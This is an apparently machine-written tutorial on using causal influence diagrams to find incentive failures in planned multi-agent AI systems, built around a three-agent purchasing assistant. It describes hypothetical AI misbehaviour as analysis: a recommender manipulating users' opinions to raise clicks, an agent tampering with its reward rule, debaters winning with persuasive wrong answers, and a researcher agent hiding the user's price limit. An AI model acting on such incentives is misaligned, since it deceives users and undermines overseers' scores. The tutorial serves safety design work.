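# Using causal influence diagrams to find failure modes of multi-agent AI designs before they are built

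## What a causal influence diagram shows

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles that represents a situation in which one or more agents make decisions. Its nodes are variables that represent features of the environment, each agent's decisions, and the quantities the modeller assumes each agent maximises. Its edges run from causes to effects, or from a piece of information to the decision it informs. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI agent would have an incentive to learn or change under a given system design. They can do this before the system is built, and the method also applies to designs in which several AI agents pass information and tasks to one another.

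### Nodes, edges and policies

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, give a small example. A script reaches a coding agent, that is, a large language model with the means to run code as well as write it. The agent either runs the script or rejects it. Two scores follow. The helpfulness score rises if the agent runs the script correctly, and the safety score falls if the agent runs a script that leaks user data or serves for hacking. (Hahm and colleagues have the agent itself write out such a diagram and consult it before acting. The example works equally well for a designer looking at the agent from outside.)

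The script is a chance node, a variable that no modelled agent chooses. The word "chance" is slightly misleading here, because somebody did choose what to put in the script, but the model does not include that person as an agent. The choice to run or reject the script is a decision node, a variable that an agent chooses. The two scores are utility nodes, quantities that the agent is supposed to maximise. An agent with several utility nodes maximises their sum.

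Four edges join these nodes. Two run from the decision to the scores, since the choice affects both. One runs from the script to the safety score, since the harm depends on what the script does. The last runs from the script to the decision and shows that the agent sees the script when it decides. An edge into a decision node is an information link, and authors often draw it dotted to set it apart. Without the link from script to decision, the diagram would show an agent that has to run or reject scripts unread. A more careful diagram would split the script into its text, which the agent sees, and its effects when run, which the agent can only guess at from the text.

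A policy is an agent's rule for turning what it sees into a decision. If scripts are either harmless or harmful and the agent can tell which, it has four non-random policies: run everything, reject everything, run only the harmless scripts, or run only the harmful ones. Without the information link, it can only run everything or reject everything.

Causal influence diagrams can't contain cycles, so feedback is usually represented by giving each moment its own nodes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues illustrate this in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* with a one-step decision process. The state at time 1 and the agent's action both influence the state at time 2, which determines the reward. If the agent sees the result and acts again, the diagram needs a second action node for the later action, so the arrows still don't form a cycle.

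### When one variable carries information about another

A directed path is a chain of edges followed in the direction of the arrows, and it marks a possible route of influence. If no directed path leads from one variable to another, changing the first cannot change the second. Information, however, can also flow against the arrows. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of rain and wet ground. Rain wets the ground and wet ground does not cause rain, yet each is evidence of the other. A designer who wants to know whether an agent could learn about a variable therefore also has to consider paths that run against the arrows.

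D-separation is a test that uses only the graph to determine whether one variable could still carry information about another once a given set of variables is known. The test depends on how the arrows connect every three neighbouring nodes on a path.

The first arrangement is a chain. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It cannot measure physical activity directly, so it relies on a step counter. Activity affects the step count, which in turn affects an estimate of distance walked. The estimate carries information about activity only through the step count, so it adds nothing once the step count is known.

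In a fork, two variables share a cause. For example, a person's activity affects both their step count and their fitness. A high count is therefore evidence of good fitness, but raising the count by shaking the step counter does not improve fitness. Once activity is known, the count gives no further information about fitness.

A collider differs from the other structures because observing its middle variable opens the route instead of closing it. Suppose an alarm rings exactly when there is a burglar, a small earthquake, or both, and that each has an independent one in a thousand chance of occurring on a given night. If we don't know whether the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake doesn't change the chance of a burglar. If we know it is ringing, the chance of a burglar is about one half, but learning that there was an earthquake lowers it to one in a thousand again, because the earthquake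 explains the alarm. The same thing happens to a lesser degree if we observe only a later effect of the alarm, such as a call from the security company.

A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle node nor anything downstream of it is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point.

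In the calorie recommender example, the path from the distance estimate to fitness runs back to the step count, back again to activity, and then forward to fitness. It contains a chain at the step count and a fork at activity. Knowing the step count blocks the path, so the distance estimate is of no further use to the recommender. Colliders cause more trouble in practice. Any decision with two or more inputs is a collider, so observing an agent's decision can link facts that were previously unrelated.

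If the graph is right, this test can prove conditional independence but not dependence. If a set Z d-separates X from Y, then P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z) under every assignment of probabilities that fits the graph, a result that Everitt and colleagues credit to Verma and Pearl in 1988. If Z does not d-separate them, some assignment makes them dependent, but others may not, so an open route still needs checking. The later tests on diagrams have the same limitation.

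A recent proof supports trusting d-separation when it finds the paths between two variables closed. In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a computer proof assistant to show that d-separation is equivalent to a definition modelled on noninterference, a notion from computer security under which changes to one part of a program cannot show up in another. The proof doesn't depend on assumptions about probability, so it is useful to a designer who has a wiring plan but no probabilities.

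### The graph and the filled-in model

A graph shows that the safety score depends on the script and on the agent's choice, but not how strongly. In a made-up example for the coding agent, one script in ten is harmful. Running any script earns one point for helpfulness, and running a harmful one loses a fixed number of points for safety.

| Policy | Expected total if a harmful run costs 5 | Expected total if it costs 0.5 |
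|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Run only harmless scripts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run only harmful scripts | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under the heavy penalty is to run only harmless scripts, while under the light penalty it is to run every script, including those that leak user data. Both columns come from the same graph, so nobody could predict from the graph alone which behaviour training would favour. The graph does show that the agent has the information it needs to refuse a harmful script, and that a score depends on whether it refuses.

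*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the filled-in version a structural causal influence model. It adds three things to the graph. Each variable gets an outside source of randomness, which stands for everything the modeller left out. Each variable other than a decision gets a function that determines its value from its parents (the nodes with edges into it) and its source of randomness. The sources of randomness get a probability distribution under which they are independent of one another. Decision nodes have no function until the agent supplies one, called the policy. With the policy π in place, every variable has a definite probability distribution, and the agent's expected utility is E[U₁ + U₂ + … | π], the average of its summed utility nodes. An optimal policy is any policy that maximizes this number.

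The 2019 paper used conditional probabilities instead of functions. Probabilities are enough for prediction and for interventions, in which someone sets a variable by hand. An intervention cuts the edges into that variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Hearing the alarm ring is evidence of a burglar, but ringing it with the test button is not, and a graph captures this difference only if its edges are causal. Functions are needed for questions about what would have happened instead, such as whether the safety score would have fallen if the agent had run a script it rejected. Answering such a question requires keeping all the outside randomness as it was on that occasion and changing only the decision. Some definitions of incentives rely on these comparisons.

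### Several agents

A multi-agent influence diagram is the same sort of graph as the single-agent version, except that each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent. Chance nodes belong to no agent. Colour usually shows which agent owns a node. When the edges are causal, *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a causal game.

Usage varies slightly on whether the probabilities are part of the diagram. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) use "diagram" for the structure alone and "model" for the structure with its probabilities filled in. Their 2023 paper counts both as part of the diagram. The 2021 usage is more convenient for work on an unbuilt design, because usually only the structure is available.

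Both papers use a hiring example. A worker, shown in red, is hard-working or lazy by temperament, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system acting for the firm, shown in blue, then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The diagram has no edge from temperament to the hiring decision, so the system cannot observe temperament, the most important information for its decision. There is also no edge from the university decision to the firm's score, so a degree can matter to the firm only as evidence of temperament.

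With two agents, the worker's best policy depends on how the system hires, so we can't define it in isolation. The standard replacement is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Agents that optimise separately could settle at a Nash equilibrium, but the outcome may still be bad.

The payoffs that Hammond and colleagues attach to the example support this. A worker gains 5 from a job, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose half of all applicants are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. In another, everybody goes to university and the system hires only graduates. The firm averages 0.5 per applicant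 in both. In the second, every worker loses 1 or 2 by getting a degree that reveals nothing, because lazy and hard-working applicants both have one. No worker can do better by skipping university alone, because the system would not hire them.

There may be more than one equilibrium, and the graph does not determine which one the agents will reach. An equilibrium always exists if every agent remembers its own earlier decisions and what it saw when it made them, but may not exist otherwise.

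### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams were invented to help people make hard decisions. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s, while *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) puts the first use in 1973. That first use was an analysis of political conflict in the Persian Gulf, meant to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. A decision tree has a branch for every combination of events, and there were too many combinations to draw. The new diagrams also needed fewer probabilities. In *Influence Diagrams* (2005), which several later authors cite under the date 1984, Howard and Matheson say the diagrams are attractive because a computer can process them and people with no technical training can still read them.

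The multi-agent version came out of a similar problem with size. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) wanted to compute equilibria in games whose trees were too large to handle. In one of their examples, landowners along a new road each decide what to build after seeing only what the neighbours immediately to the north have built. The game tree grows exponentially with the number of landowners, while the diagram grows linearly. Later work builds on the journal version (Koller and Milch, 2003). Both versions also define strategic relevance, which holds between two decisions when choosing one well may require knowing the policy behind the other.

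Sources disagree about how causal these diagrams were. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Hammond and colleagues say the motive was computational, and that paths between variables nobody chooses need not be causal. Their reading seems better, because Koller and Milch's 2001 paper presents the diagrams as a compact way to represent and solve games.

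In the 1970s, analysts drew influence diagrams to work out what a client should do. From 2019, Everitt and his co-authors, several of them at DeepMind, "invert the perspective", as they put it in *Agent Incentives*, and use the diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to optimise an objective. If training pushes a system towards policies that score well, it is a fair guess that the trained system will tend to exploit whatever an optimal policy would. They derive from the graph which variables an agent could gain from observing and which it could gain from controlling. For this use, every edge had to be causal, which older influence diagrams did not need.

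The formalism is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on it to study the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The paper defines a diagram in the usual way, with chance, decision and utility variables, and edges into decisions that represent information.

### How it differs from a data-flow drawing

Engineers who plan a system of several AI agents already draw boxes and arrows to show what each component sends to the others, and much of that drawing can be reused in a causal influence diagram. Muhia (2023) says that anyone who chains calls to language models implicitly creates a causal graph, and treats the diagrams as a notation for data flow, components and steps.

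*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* lists four things that a diagram specifies: the agents' decisions, their objectives, the causal relationships in the environment, and the limits on what each agent knows. The engineer's data-flow drawing shows the last of these well but omits the objectives. If the coding agent's safety score is deleted, the data-flow drawing stays the same, because the script still goes to the agent and the agent still runs it or rejects it. The causal influence diagram loses a utility node, which represented the agent's only reason to reject a script. Running every script now earns 1 point on average, against 0.9 for running only the harmless ones.

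A data-flow drawing also tends to leave out what happens outside the software. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and is scored on clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks. An engineer drawing the data flow would have no reason to include the opinions, because no message carries them between components. But the system could raise its score by changing those opinions, making its users more polarised and so more predictable.

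Neither comparison needed a working system. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) deliberately focuses on frameworks, meaning ways of building or training an AI system or placing it in an environment, rather than on implementations. A designer can look for faults before writing code or training a model because the diagram requires only three lists: the components, noting which ones make choices; the links, covering what information each component receives and what it can affect, inside the software and outside it; and the scores, each with its owner.

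## Drawing the diagram of a planned multi-agent system

Once a designer has listed the components, links and scores, the safest place to start drawing is with the outcomes that matter, because a drawing that starts with the components tends to become a data-flow diagram.

### A purchasing assistant with three agents

One example is a purchasing assistant made up of three AI agents. A user types a request, say for running shoes under a certain price. A researcher reads an offer's web page and writes a report. A buyer reads the report and proposes either to order the shoes or to buy nothing. A checker approves or refuses the proposal, and no order goes out without its approval.

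The outcome that matters is how well the result suits the user (S). It depends directly on what the user wants (P), the quality of the offer (Q), the buyer's choice (B) and the checker's approval (K), so each has an edge into S. P includes any preferences the user left out of the request, such as wanting wide shoes. No agent can observe P.

The next step is to add the agents and their scores. The researcher chooses the report (R), the buyer chooses B and the checker chooses K. The researcher and the buyer each earn a point when the checker approves, so K has an edge to each of their scores. The checker's score depends on how well the result suits the user, so S has an edge to the checker's score.

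Then the designer lists what each agent sees. The researcher sees the typed request (I) and the text of the web page (T). The buyer sees only the report. The checker sees the report and the buyer's choice.

The last step before testing is to look for causes that two nodes share. What the user wants (P) affects both the request (I) and the user's eventual satisfaction (S), so P gets an edge to I as well as to S. How good the shoes are (Q) affects both the page (T) and the user's satisfaction, so Q gets an edge to T as well as to S.

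| Node | Meaning | Type | Edges come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | what the user wants | chance | none |
| I | the typed request | chance | P |
| Q | quality of the offer | chance | none |
| T | text of the offer's web page | chance | Q |
| R | the researcher's report | decision | I, T |
| B | the buyer's choice | decision | R |
| K | the checker's approval | decision | R, B |
| S | how well the result suits the user | chance | P, Q, B, K |
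| Researcher's score | 1 if the checker approves | utility | K |
| Buyer's score | 1 if the checker approves | utility | K |
| Checker's score | rises with S | utility | S |

Shared causes are easy to miss when they lie inside the agents. If all three agents run on the same base model, a sentence that misleads one of them may well mislead the others. One way to draw this is to separate the text each agent receives from how the agent reads it. Each agent's reading becomes a chance node, and the base model is a parent of all of these nodes. Drawing an edge directly from the base model to each decision would be wrong, because an edge into a decision is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram of the basic purchasing assistant has no reading nodes and assumes three separately trained models.

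Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) advise in *Discovering Agents* that it should be clear how to measure each variable and how to set it by hand, and that its possible values should cover every case without overlapping. They also advise that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. This is why the buyer here can propose to buy nothing, and the checker can approve or refuse that proposal too. If K meant "approves the order", it would have no sensible value when there was no order. P is harder to fit to the advice because nobody can set what a user wants, but a designer can still imagine swapping in a different user, or recruit testers and tell them what to shop for.

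### Testing each edge

A finished diagram is a set of claims about cause and effect, some of which may be false. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives a rule for checking them. There should be a directed path from X to Y if and only if an intervention on X could affect Y. To decide whether to draw an edge from X to Y, Kenton and colleagues vary X while holding every other variable fixed. They draw the edge if Y responds under at least one setting of the other variables.

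Changing the report (R) may lead the buyer to choose different shoes, which can affect the user's satisfaction (S), so the diagram needs a path from R to S. If the buyer's choice and the checker's approval stay fixed, the same shoes arrive even if the report changes, so the diagram has no direct edge from R to S.

There is no edge from the web page (T) to customer satisfaction (S), because rewriting the page does not change the shoes. Adding one is a more tempting mistake, since good pages and happy customers probably go together in a shop's records. That correlation comes from the quality of the shoes (Q), as decent shoes tend to get decent descriptions.

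The test can also reveal an unstated assumption. If the researcher passed the request to a search engine, a different request would bring up a different page about different shoes, and the diagram would need routes from I to both T and Q. The table therefore describes only a design in which the offer is settled beforehand, for instance because the operator supplies offers one at a time from a fixed catalogue. If the researcher chose its own search terms, the diagram would need another decision node upstream of the page.

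A single edge can separate two systems whose code is identical. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes a system that answers questions and earns reward for accuracy. If it labels images, its answer has no effect on what the image shows. If it predicts stock prices and traders act on its predictions, there is an edge from the answer to the world. A forecast that a company's shares will be worthless could then bankrupt the company and earn full reward. (Counterfactual oracles, which earn reward as if nobody had read the answer, are an attempt to remove the incentive this creates.)

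The paper also has a requirement about information. If X and Y are still dependent once Z is known, the graph must not d-separate them given Z. If the designer left out P, the graph would d-separate the request, I, from S given Q, B and K. This would mean that once we knew which shoes the user got and how good they were, knowing the request would not help us predict whether the shoes suited the user. That is false, because someone who asked for running shoes and got decent hiking boots is likely to be unhappy. Adding an edge from I to S would restore the dependence but misrepresent its cause, since retyping the request doesn't change how well a given pair of shoes suits the user.

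For an unbuilt system, these tests are thought experiments, a use that Kenton and colleagues explicitly allow for. Running all of them in a simulator would be laborious. The eleven variables form 110 ordered pairs, and even if each variable had only two values, each pair would have to be tested under up to 512 settings of the other nine. A designer who understands the system can rule out most of these pairs immediately, though an agent may later open a channel that nobody thought to test.

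Software can check the form of a diagram but not whether its edges are true. Hahm and colleagues give a language model the task instruction and a list of available actions, and it builds the diagram by calling functions that add nodes and edges. A verifier then checks for cycles and disconnected parts. It would pass a diagram of a purchasing assistant with an edge from T to S, even if that edge were false. At each step of the task, the model can revise the diagram based on what it has just observed.

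### Deciding whether a component is an agent

The diagram so far shows the checker as an agent, but whether it is one depends on how the designer builds it. It could be a model trained to raise its score, or a short script that refuses any order over a fixed price. Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) is on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right succeeds with probability

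pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and going left succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right.

Now suppose somebody usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1. Going right then succeeds with probability only 0.3, so a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It also goes left if only the ice changes, getting so bad that p = 0.25. If both change, it goes right again. The mouse counts as an agent because it changes its choice when the consequences of that choice change. Kenton and colleagues contrast it with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

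An ordinary influence diagram cannot show this adaptation, because p and q are not nodes in it. The paper therefore gives every variable a mechanism node for the rule that determines it from its parents. The mechanism of X is the iciness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese distribution q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Lifting the mouse onto another square changes X in only one run, so the policy has no chance to adapt. Changing the ice changes the mechanism of X in every run, so the mouse can learn about it. Since the policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, the mechanisms of X and U each have an edge into the mechanism of D.

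The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. The utility has no further effects to cut off, so the edge from its mechanism to the policy remains under the same test. That edge disappears, however, if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues call an edge that behaves this way terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

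Suppose the operator reversed the meaning of approval, so that approved orders were cancelled and refused ones went out. A checker trained under the new arrangement would learn to swap its verdicts, while a script would keep refusing expensive orders. By this test, K is a decision node if the checker is a trained model and a chance node if it is a script. If it is a script, the diagram also omits the checker's score and has two agents.

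Whether a system counts as an agent by this definition can depend on whether its training is included. If a heater started cooling the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, most policies produced by reinforcement learning are frozen after training, so they count as agents only when the training is included. It makes sense to include training in a diagram of an unbuilt system, because the designer wants to predict what policy it will produce. An off-the-shelf language model with a prompt is a harder case, because nobody trained it to get reports approved. A useful test is whether it would write different reports if the prompt described different consequences. If it wouldn't, the researcher's score in the diagram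 is only a guess about the model's objective.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. They also show two ways it can fail. When a human and a robot share one utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. This is a reason to give the researcher and the buyer separate score nodes, even though both scores only record approval. The procedure also wrongly labels an agent's decision as a chance node if the decision has no path to that agent's score.

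The most serious problem Kenton and colleagues raise is that two systems with the same diagram can give their agents different incentives. An earlier proposal was to score the click-driven recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. The ordinary diagram then has no path from the user's changed opinions to the score, so the design looks safe. But the operator would probably have fitted the model to data on how past users behaved. If users reacted to posts differently, the fitted model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender would still be steering opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis on the ordinary diagram is reliable only when no mechanism except an agent's policy has incoming edges. The purchasing assistant would break this condition if the operator replaced the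 checker's score with a prediction of satisfaction learned from earlier customers.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that somebody has to label the mechanism nodes by hand and that the test gives only a yes-or-no result. They instead measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random. In their version, the mouse can see the cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. The measure needs a policy or a record of behaviour, so it can't be computed for an untrained checker,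 but a designer could use it on an existing model before adding that model to the diagram.

### How much detail to draw

A designer can draw more than one accurate diagram of the same system, mostly by splitting or merging variables. S, which represents how well the shoes suit the user, is a good candidate for splitting. The basic purchasing assistant example assumes that the operator measures S accurately, but an operator will probably ask the user for a rating, and the checker's score will then depend on that rating. A single node for both S and the rating can't show the checker raising the rating without pleasing the user.

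*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* has a similar example. Its basic diagram of reinforcement learning has one node for the state of the world at each moment, and a fixed rule turns the state into reward. In reality, a physical device that is part of the world computes the reward. Once the diagram has a separate node for the reward rule, an edge from the agent's action to that node shows that the agent could raise its reward by tampering with the rule. Nobody could find this problem by looking at the basic diagram, which is correct only for a system in which tampering is impossible.

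A designer sometimes has to split one system's decisions into several nodes. In debate, a training method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a user's question, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. The 2019 diagram of debate has a separate node for every statement. If all of one system's statements shared a node, the two systems' replies to each other would create a cycle, which a causal influence diagram can't contain. Separate nodes also show the designer which statements each system has heard before each reply.

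The debate diagram also shows that leaving out a variable can hide a failure mode. It has nodes for the question, the statements, the user's judgement and the two rewards, but none for whether an answer is correct. Adding one makes it obvious that the rewards depend on the judgement and not directly on the truth, so a persuasive wrong answer can win. The user's judgement belongs to neither system and the user has no score, which is reasonable if the user's habits of judgement are fixed. The checker in the purchasing assistant has a similar job, but it is a trained model with its own score, so its approval has to be a decision node.

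Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services raise the opposite difficulty, which is how to represent the system as a whole. Drexler argued in 2019 that the main danger comes from large collections of AI services that each have limited resources and a short-term goal but are very capable in combination. The paper's diagram of his proposal gives each service its own decision and score, and one service's output can be another's input. This makes each service's information and objective easy to see. But no node represents what the whole collection is doing, and the paper concedes that the overall system "does not naturally fit into this view". The simple diagram also leaves out services that build and train other services, which Drexler's proposal allows.

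Merging the services into one agent would make their combined influence visible again, but it would hide which service has which information. Kenton and colleagues show how the choice of agents can change an analyst's conclusions, using an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, while the critic's score is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward. The system as a whole is trying to influence both the state of the world and the reward. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one can draw it, apparently reasonably, with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, the state and the reward are not on the path from the critic's prediction to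 its score, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them.

This system has two agents under the adaptation test. If the designer merges them into a single agent that picks actions for reward, the diagram correctly shows the incentive to influence the world. Both diagrams are accurate. For a multi-agent design, it seems wise to draw a coarse diagram alongside the detailed one and to be suspicious if an incentive appears in only one of them.

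A designer can usually leave out a node that only passes influence along, and connect its parents directly to its children. The 2019 paper does this with a learned reward model, which depends on the feedback data. It has to keep the human preferences behind the data, because they make separate pieces of feedback agree with one another. P and Q have to stay in the purchasing assistant's diagram for the same reason. If the designer leaves out a score, however, the score's parents take over its role, as Kenton and colleagues note. Without the checker's score, the procedure would therefore label S as a utility. This does little harm here, because the checker's score depends only on S.

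The designer has a similar choice with sub-agents. Suppose the researcher gives long pages to a smaller model to summarise. The designer can draw the summary as a chance node between T and R, or as a decision with its own score. For training methods that use earlier AI systems to help train later ones, the 2019 paper treats the earlier systems as part of the process that generates the training data. Drawing them as agents made the diagrams more complicated without adding much insight. The adaptation test is a reasonable rule for the summariser. If anyone trains it on whether its summaries lead to approved orders, it needs a decision node and a score. A chance node is enough for a general-purpose summariser that nobody trains further.

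### Time and memory

The basic purchasing assistant makes one purchase. If an assistant makes many, the designer has to copy the diagram for each purchase and work out which edges run between the copies. Two or three copies are usually enough to show the pattern.

What an agent already knows affects which links matter. In the 2019 paper's simplest diagram, the agent knows how its environment works and needs to see only the current state. When an agent doesn't know how its environment works, past actions and rewards are useful evidence, so the diagram needs information links from them. For example, if the researcher doesn't know how strict the checker is, the link from the first approval to the second report matters because it lets the researcher learn what gets approved. There may also be edges outside the software. A researcher with an account on the shop's site could post a review after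 the first purchase, which would create an edge from that action to the page's text on the next visit.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* draws memory as a variable, whereas many standard models of repeated decisions assume that the agent keeps track of everything relevant it has seen. In one example, a consumer can't tell whether a rise in income is permanent. A memory node lets the consumer carry information from one period to the next instead of using only what it currently observes. In a further version, the consumer chooses how accurately to remember and pays for the accuracy. Drawing memory this way suits language-model agents because a designer often decides what an agent retains between tasks. If the researcher keeps a file of notes, the file should be a node, with edges from whatever the researcher writes into it and an information link to each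 later report.

### Composing a diagram from modules

Separate teams may build the researcher and the rest of the purchasing assistant, and each may want to draw only its own part. The 2026 paper also gives a condition for joining two such models. A model can have open inputs, which are variables to which it assigns neither a probability distribution nor a rule. Two models can be joined if every variable they share is an open input of one of them. The combined model has all the nodes and edges of both, and the paper calls the shared variables the bridge.

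A designer can split the purchasing assistant into a research module, containing P, I, Q, T and R, and a purchase module, containing B, K, S and the three scores. The bridge between them consists of P, Q and R. The report R is the only message that passes from the researcher to the others, but S also depends on P and Q, so these have to be open inputs of the purchase module too. If a team tested the purchase module with made-up reports and drew P and Q independently of them, the reports in the test would carry no information about shoes or users.

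The paper illustrates the same point with a consumer who lives for two periods. Normally, only savings connect the periods. But if the consumer gets used to a high standard of living, spending in the first period also reduces enjoyment in the second, so the bridge has to include past spending as well as savings. In general, each additional channel from earlier decisions to later outcomes may enlarge the bridge.

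A good cut can save a lot of computation. Suppose the bridge is d-separated from the later module's utilities, given that module's decisions and what the agent sees when making them. Then one can find the best policy for the later module first, for each value of the bridge, and use the results to solve the earlier module. With 1,000 candidate policies in each module and ten possible values of the bridge, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million. The purchasing assistant does not meet the condition, because P and Q affect S and neither the buyer nor the checker sees them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper proves its result only for a single agent, leaving multi-agent systems to future work. Even so, the purchasing assistant presents a real obstacle to this method, because how much the checker should trust a favourable report depends on the conditions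 under which the researcher writes one.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents built from modules that predict the effects of actions. Models trained on records of past behaviour learn which actions and states tend to occur together, which is not the same as learning what an action will cause. The paper finds that a wrong prediction about an intervention in one module can spread to the modules that depend on it, and that predictions become less reliable as the chain of modules gets longer. Each team should therefore test its own edges by intervention before anyone joins the parts, and then test the edges between the parts, which neither team could have checked alone.

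## Checking that the user's request reaches every agent

Once the edges are right, one of the simplest faults to look for is an agent that acts for the user without having seen the user's request. In the purchasing assistant, only the researcher sees the typed request (I). Suppose the user asks for running shoes under $100, and the page offers a pair at $140. The researcher reports that they are good running shoes at 20% off the usual price, but doesn't mention the $100 limit. The buyer proposes to order them and the checker approves, because neither has seen the request.

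### Muhia's rules

Muhia (2023), in *Answer Set Programming for Automated Verification of Intent Consistency*, proposed a program that finds this fault automatically by searching the design's diagram for missing links. He developed it at the eighth Alignment Jam, a hackathon on verification. The program tests for a property he calls "intent consistency", which a design has only if the user's request, node I, links directly to every decision.

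The rules use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a solver looks for sets of statements, called answer sets, that fit all of them. A fact holds unconditionally. For example, `link("I", "R")` records the edge from the request to the report. An ordinary rule lets the solver conclude what is to the left of `:-` when everything to the right is true. A rule with nothing on the left is an integrity constraint, and the solver rejects any candidate set in which the right-hand side is true. Capitalised names are variables, and names in quotation marks are particular nodes.

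| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `path(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).` | An edge from X to Y is a path from X to Y. |
| `path(X, Y) :- link(X, Z), path(Z, Y).` | An edge from X to Z, followed by a path from Z to Y, is also a path from X to Y. |
| `direct_link(I, D) :- link(I, D), decision(D).` | An edge into a decision is a direct link. |
| `:- decision(D), not direct_link("I", D).` | No decision may lack a direct link from I. |
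| `:- decision(D), not direct_link("C", D).` | No decision may lack a direct link from C. |
| `check(Node) :- decision(Node), path("I", Node).` | A decision passes the check if there is a path to it from I. |

Two more lines make the solver, clingo, print the direct links and the decisions that pass the check. The rules leave no choices open, so a diagram has at most one answer set. Clingo prints both lists if the diagram satisfies both constraints. If even one decision breaks either constraint, it reports that the program is unsatisfiable and prints neither. Muhia suggests calling such a diagram "incorrect".

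A comment in the code describes a link from "I or C", but the rules require both, so a decision that sees only the request fails the check. Any diagram that has a decision but no node called C therefore can't satisfy the rules, and the post doesn't say what C stands for.

The path check is also redundant. A single edge counts as a path, so if every decision has a direct link from I, every decision has a path from I. If some decision has no direct link, the path check could show whether the request reaches it by another route, but clingo prints nothing in that case. The `I` in the third rule has no quotation marks, so clingo treats it as a variable, and the list of direct links includes every information link in the diagram, such as the one from the web page to the report. This does no harm, because the constraints refer to `"I"` in quotation marks.

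The most inconvenient problem is that a failed design produces only the word "unsatisfiable". A designer can find the gap by eye with three agents, but it would take a while with thirty. Muhia named his rules after an earlier paper that addresses this problem, apparently *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large Biological Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Gebser, Schaub and colleagues, 2010). Gebser and colleagues compare measurements from cells with a graph of which genes and proteins raise or lower which others. In one example, the level of a protein called LacY goes up although both influences on it push it down, so the graph and the measurements can't both be right. When they find no answer set, they search for the smallest parts of the graph that are inconsistent with the data, so that a biologist knows where to look.

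Their problem also needs a solver more than Muhia's does. Some of their measurements are missing, so the solver has to try values for them, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. To find a missing request link, a designer only has to go through a list of edges.

### A version that names the gap

The fix is to replace the constraints with rules that list the offending decisions:

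```
path(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- link(X, Z), path(Z, Y).
no_link(D) :- decision(D), not link("I", D).
no_path(D) :- decision(D), not path("I", D).
#show no_link/1.
#show no_path/1.
```

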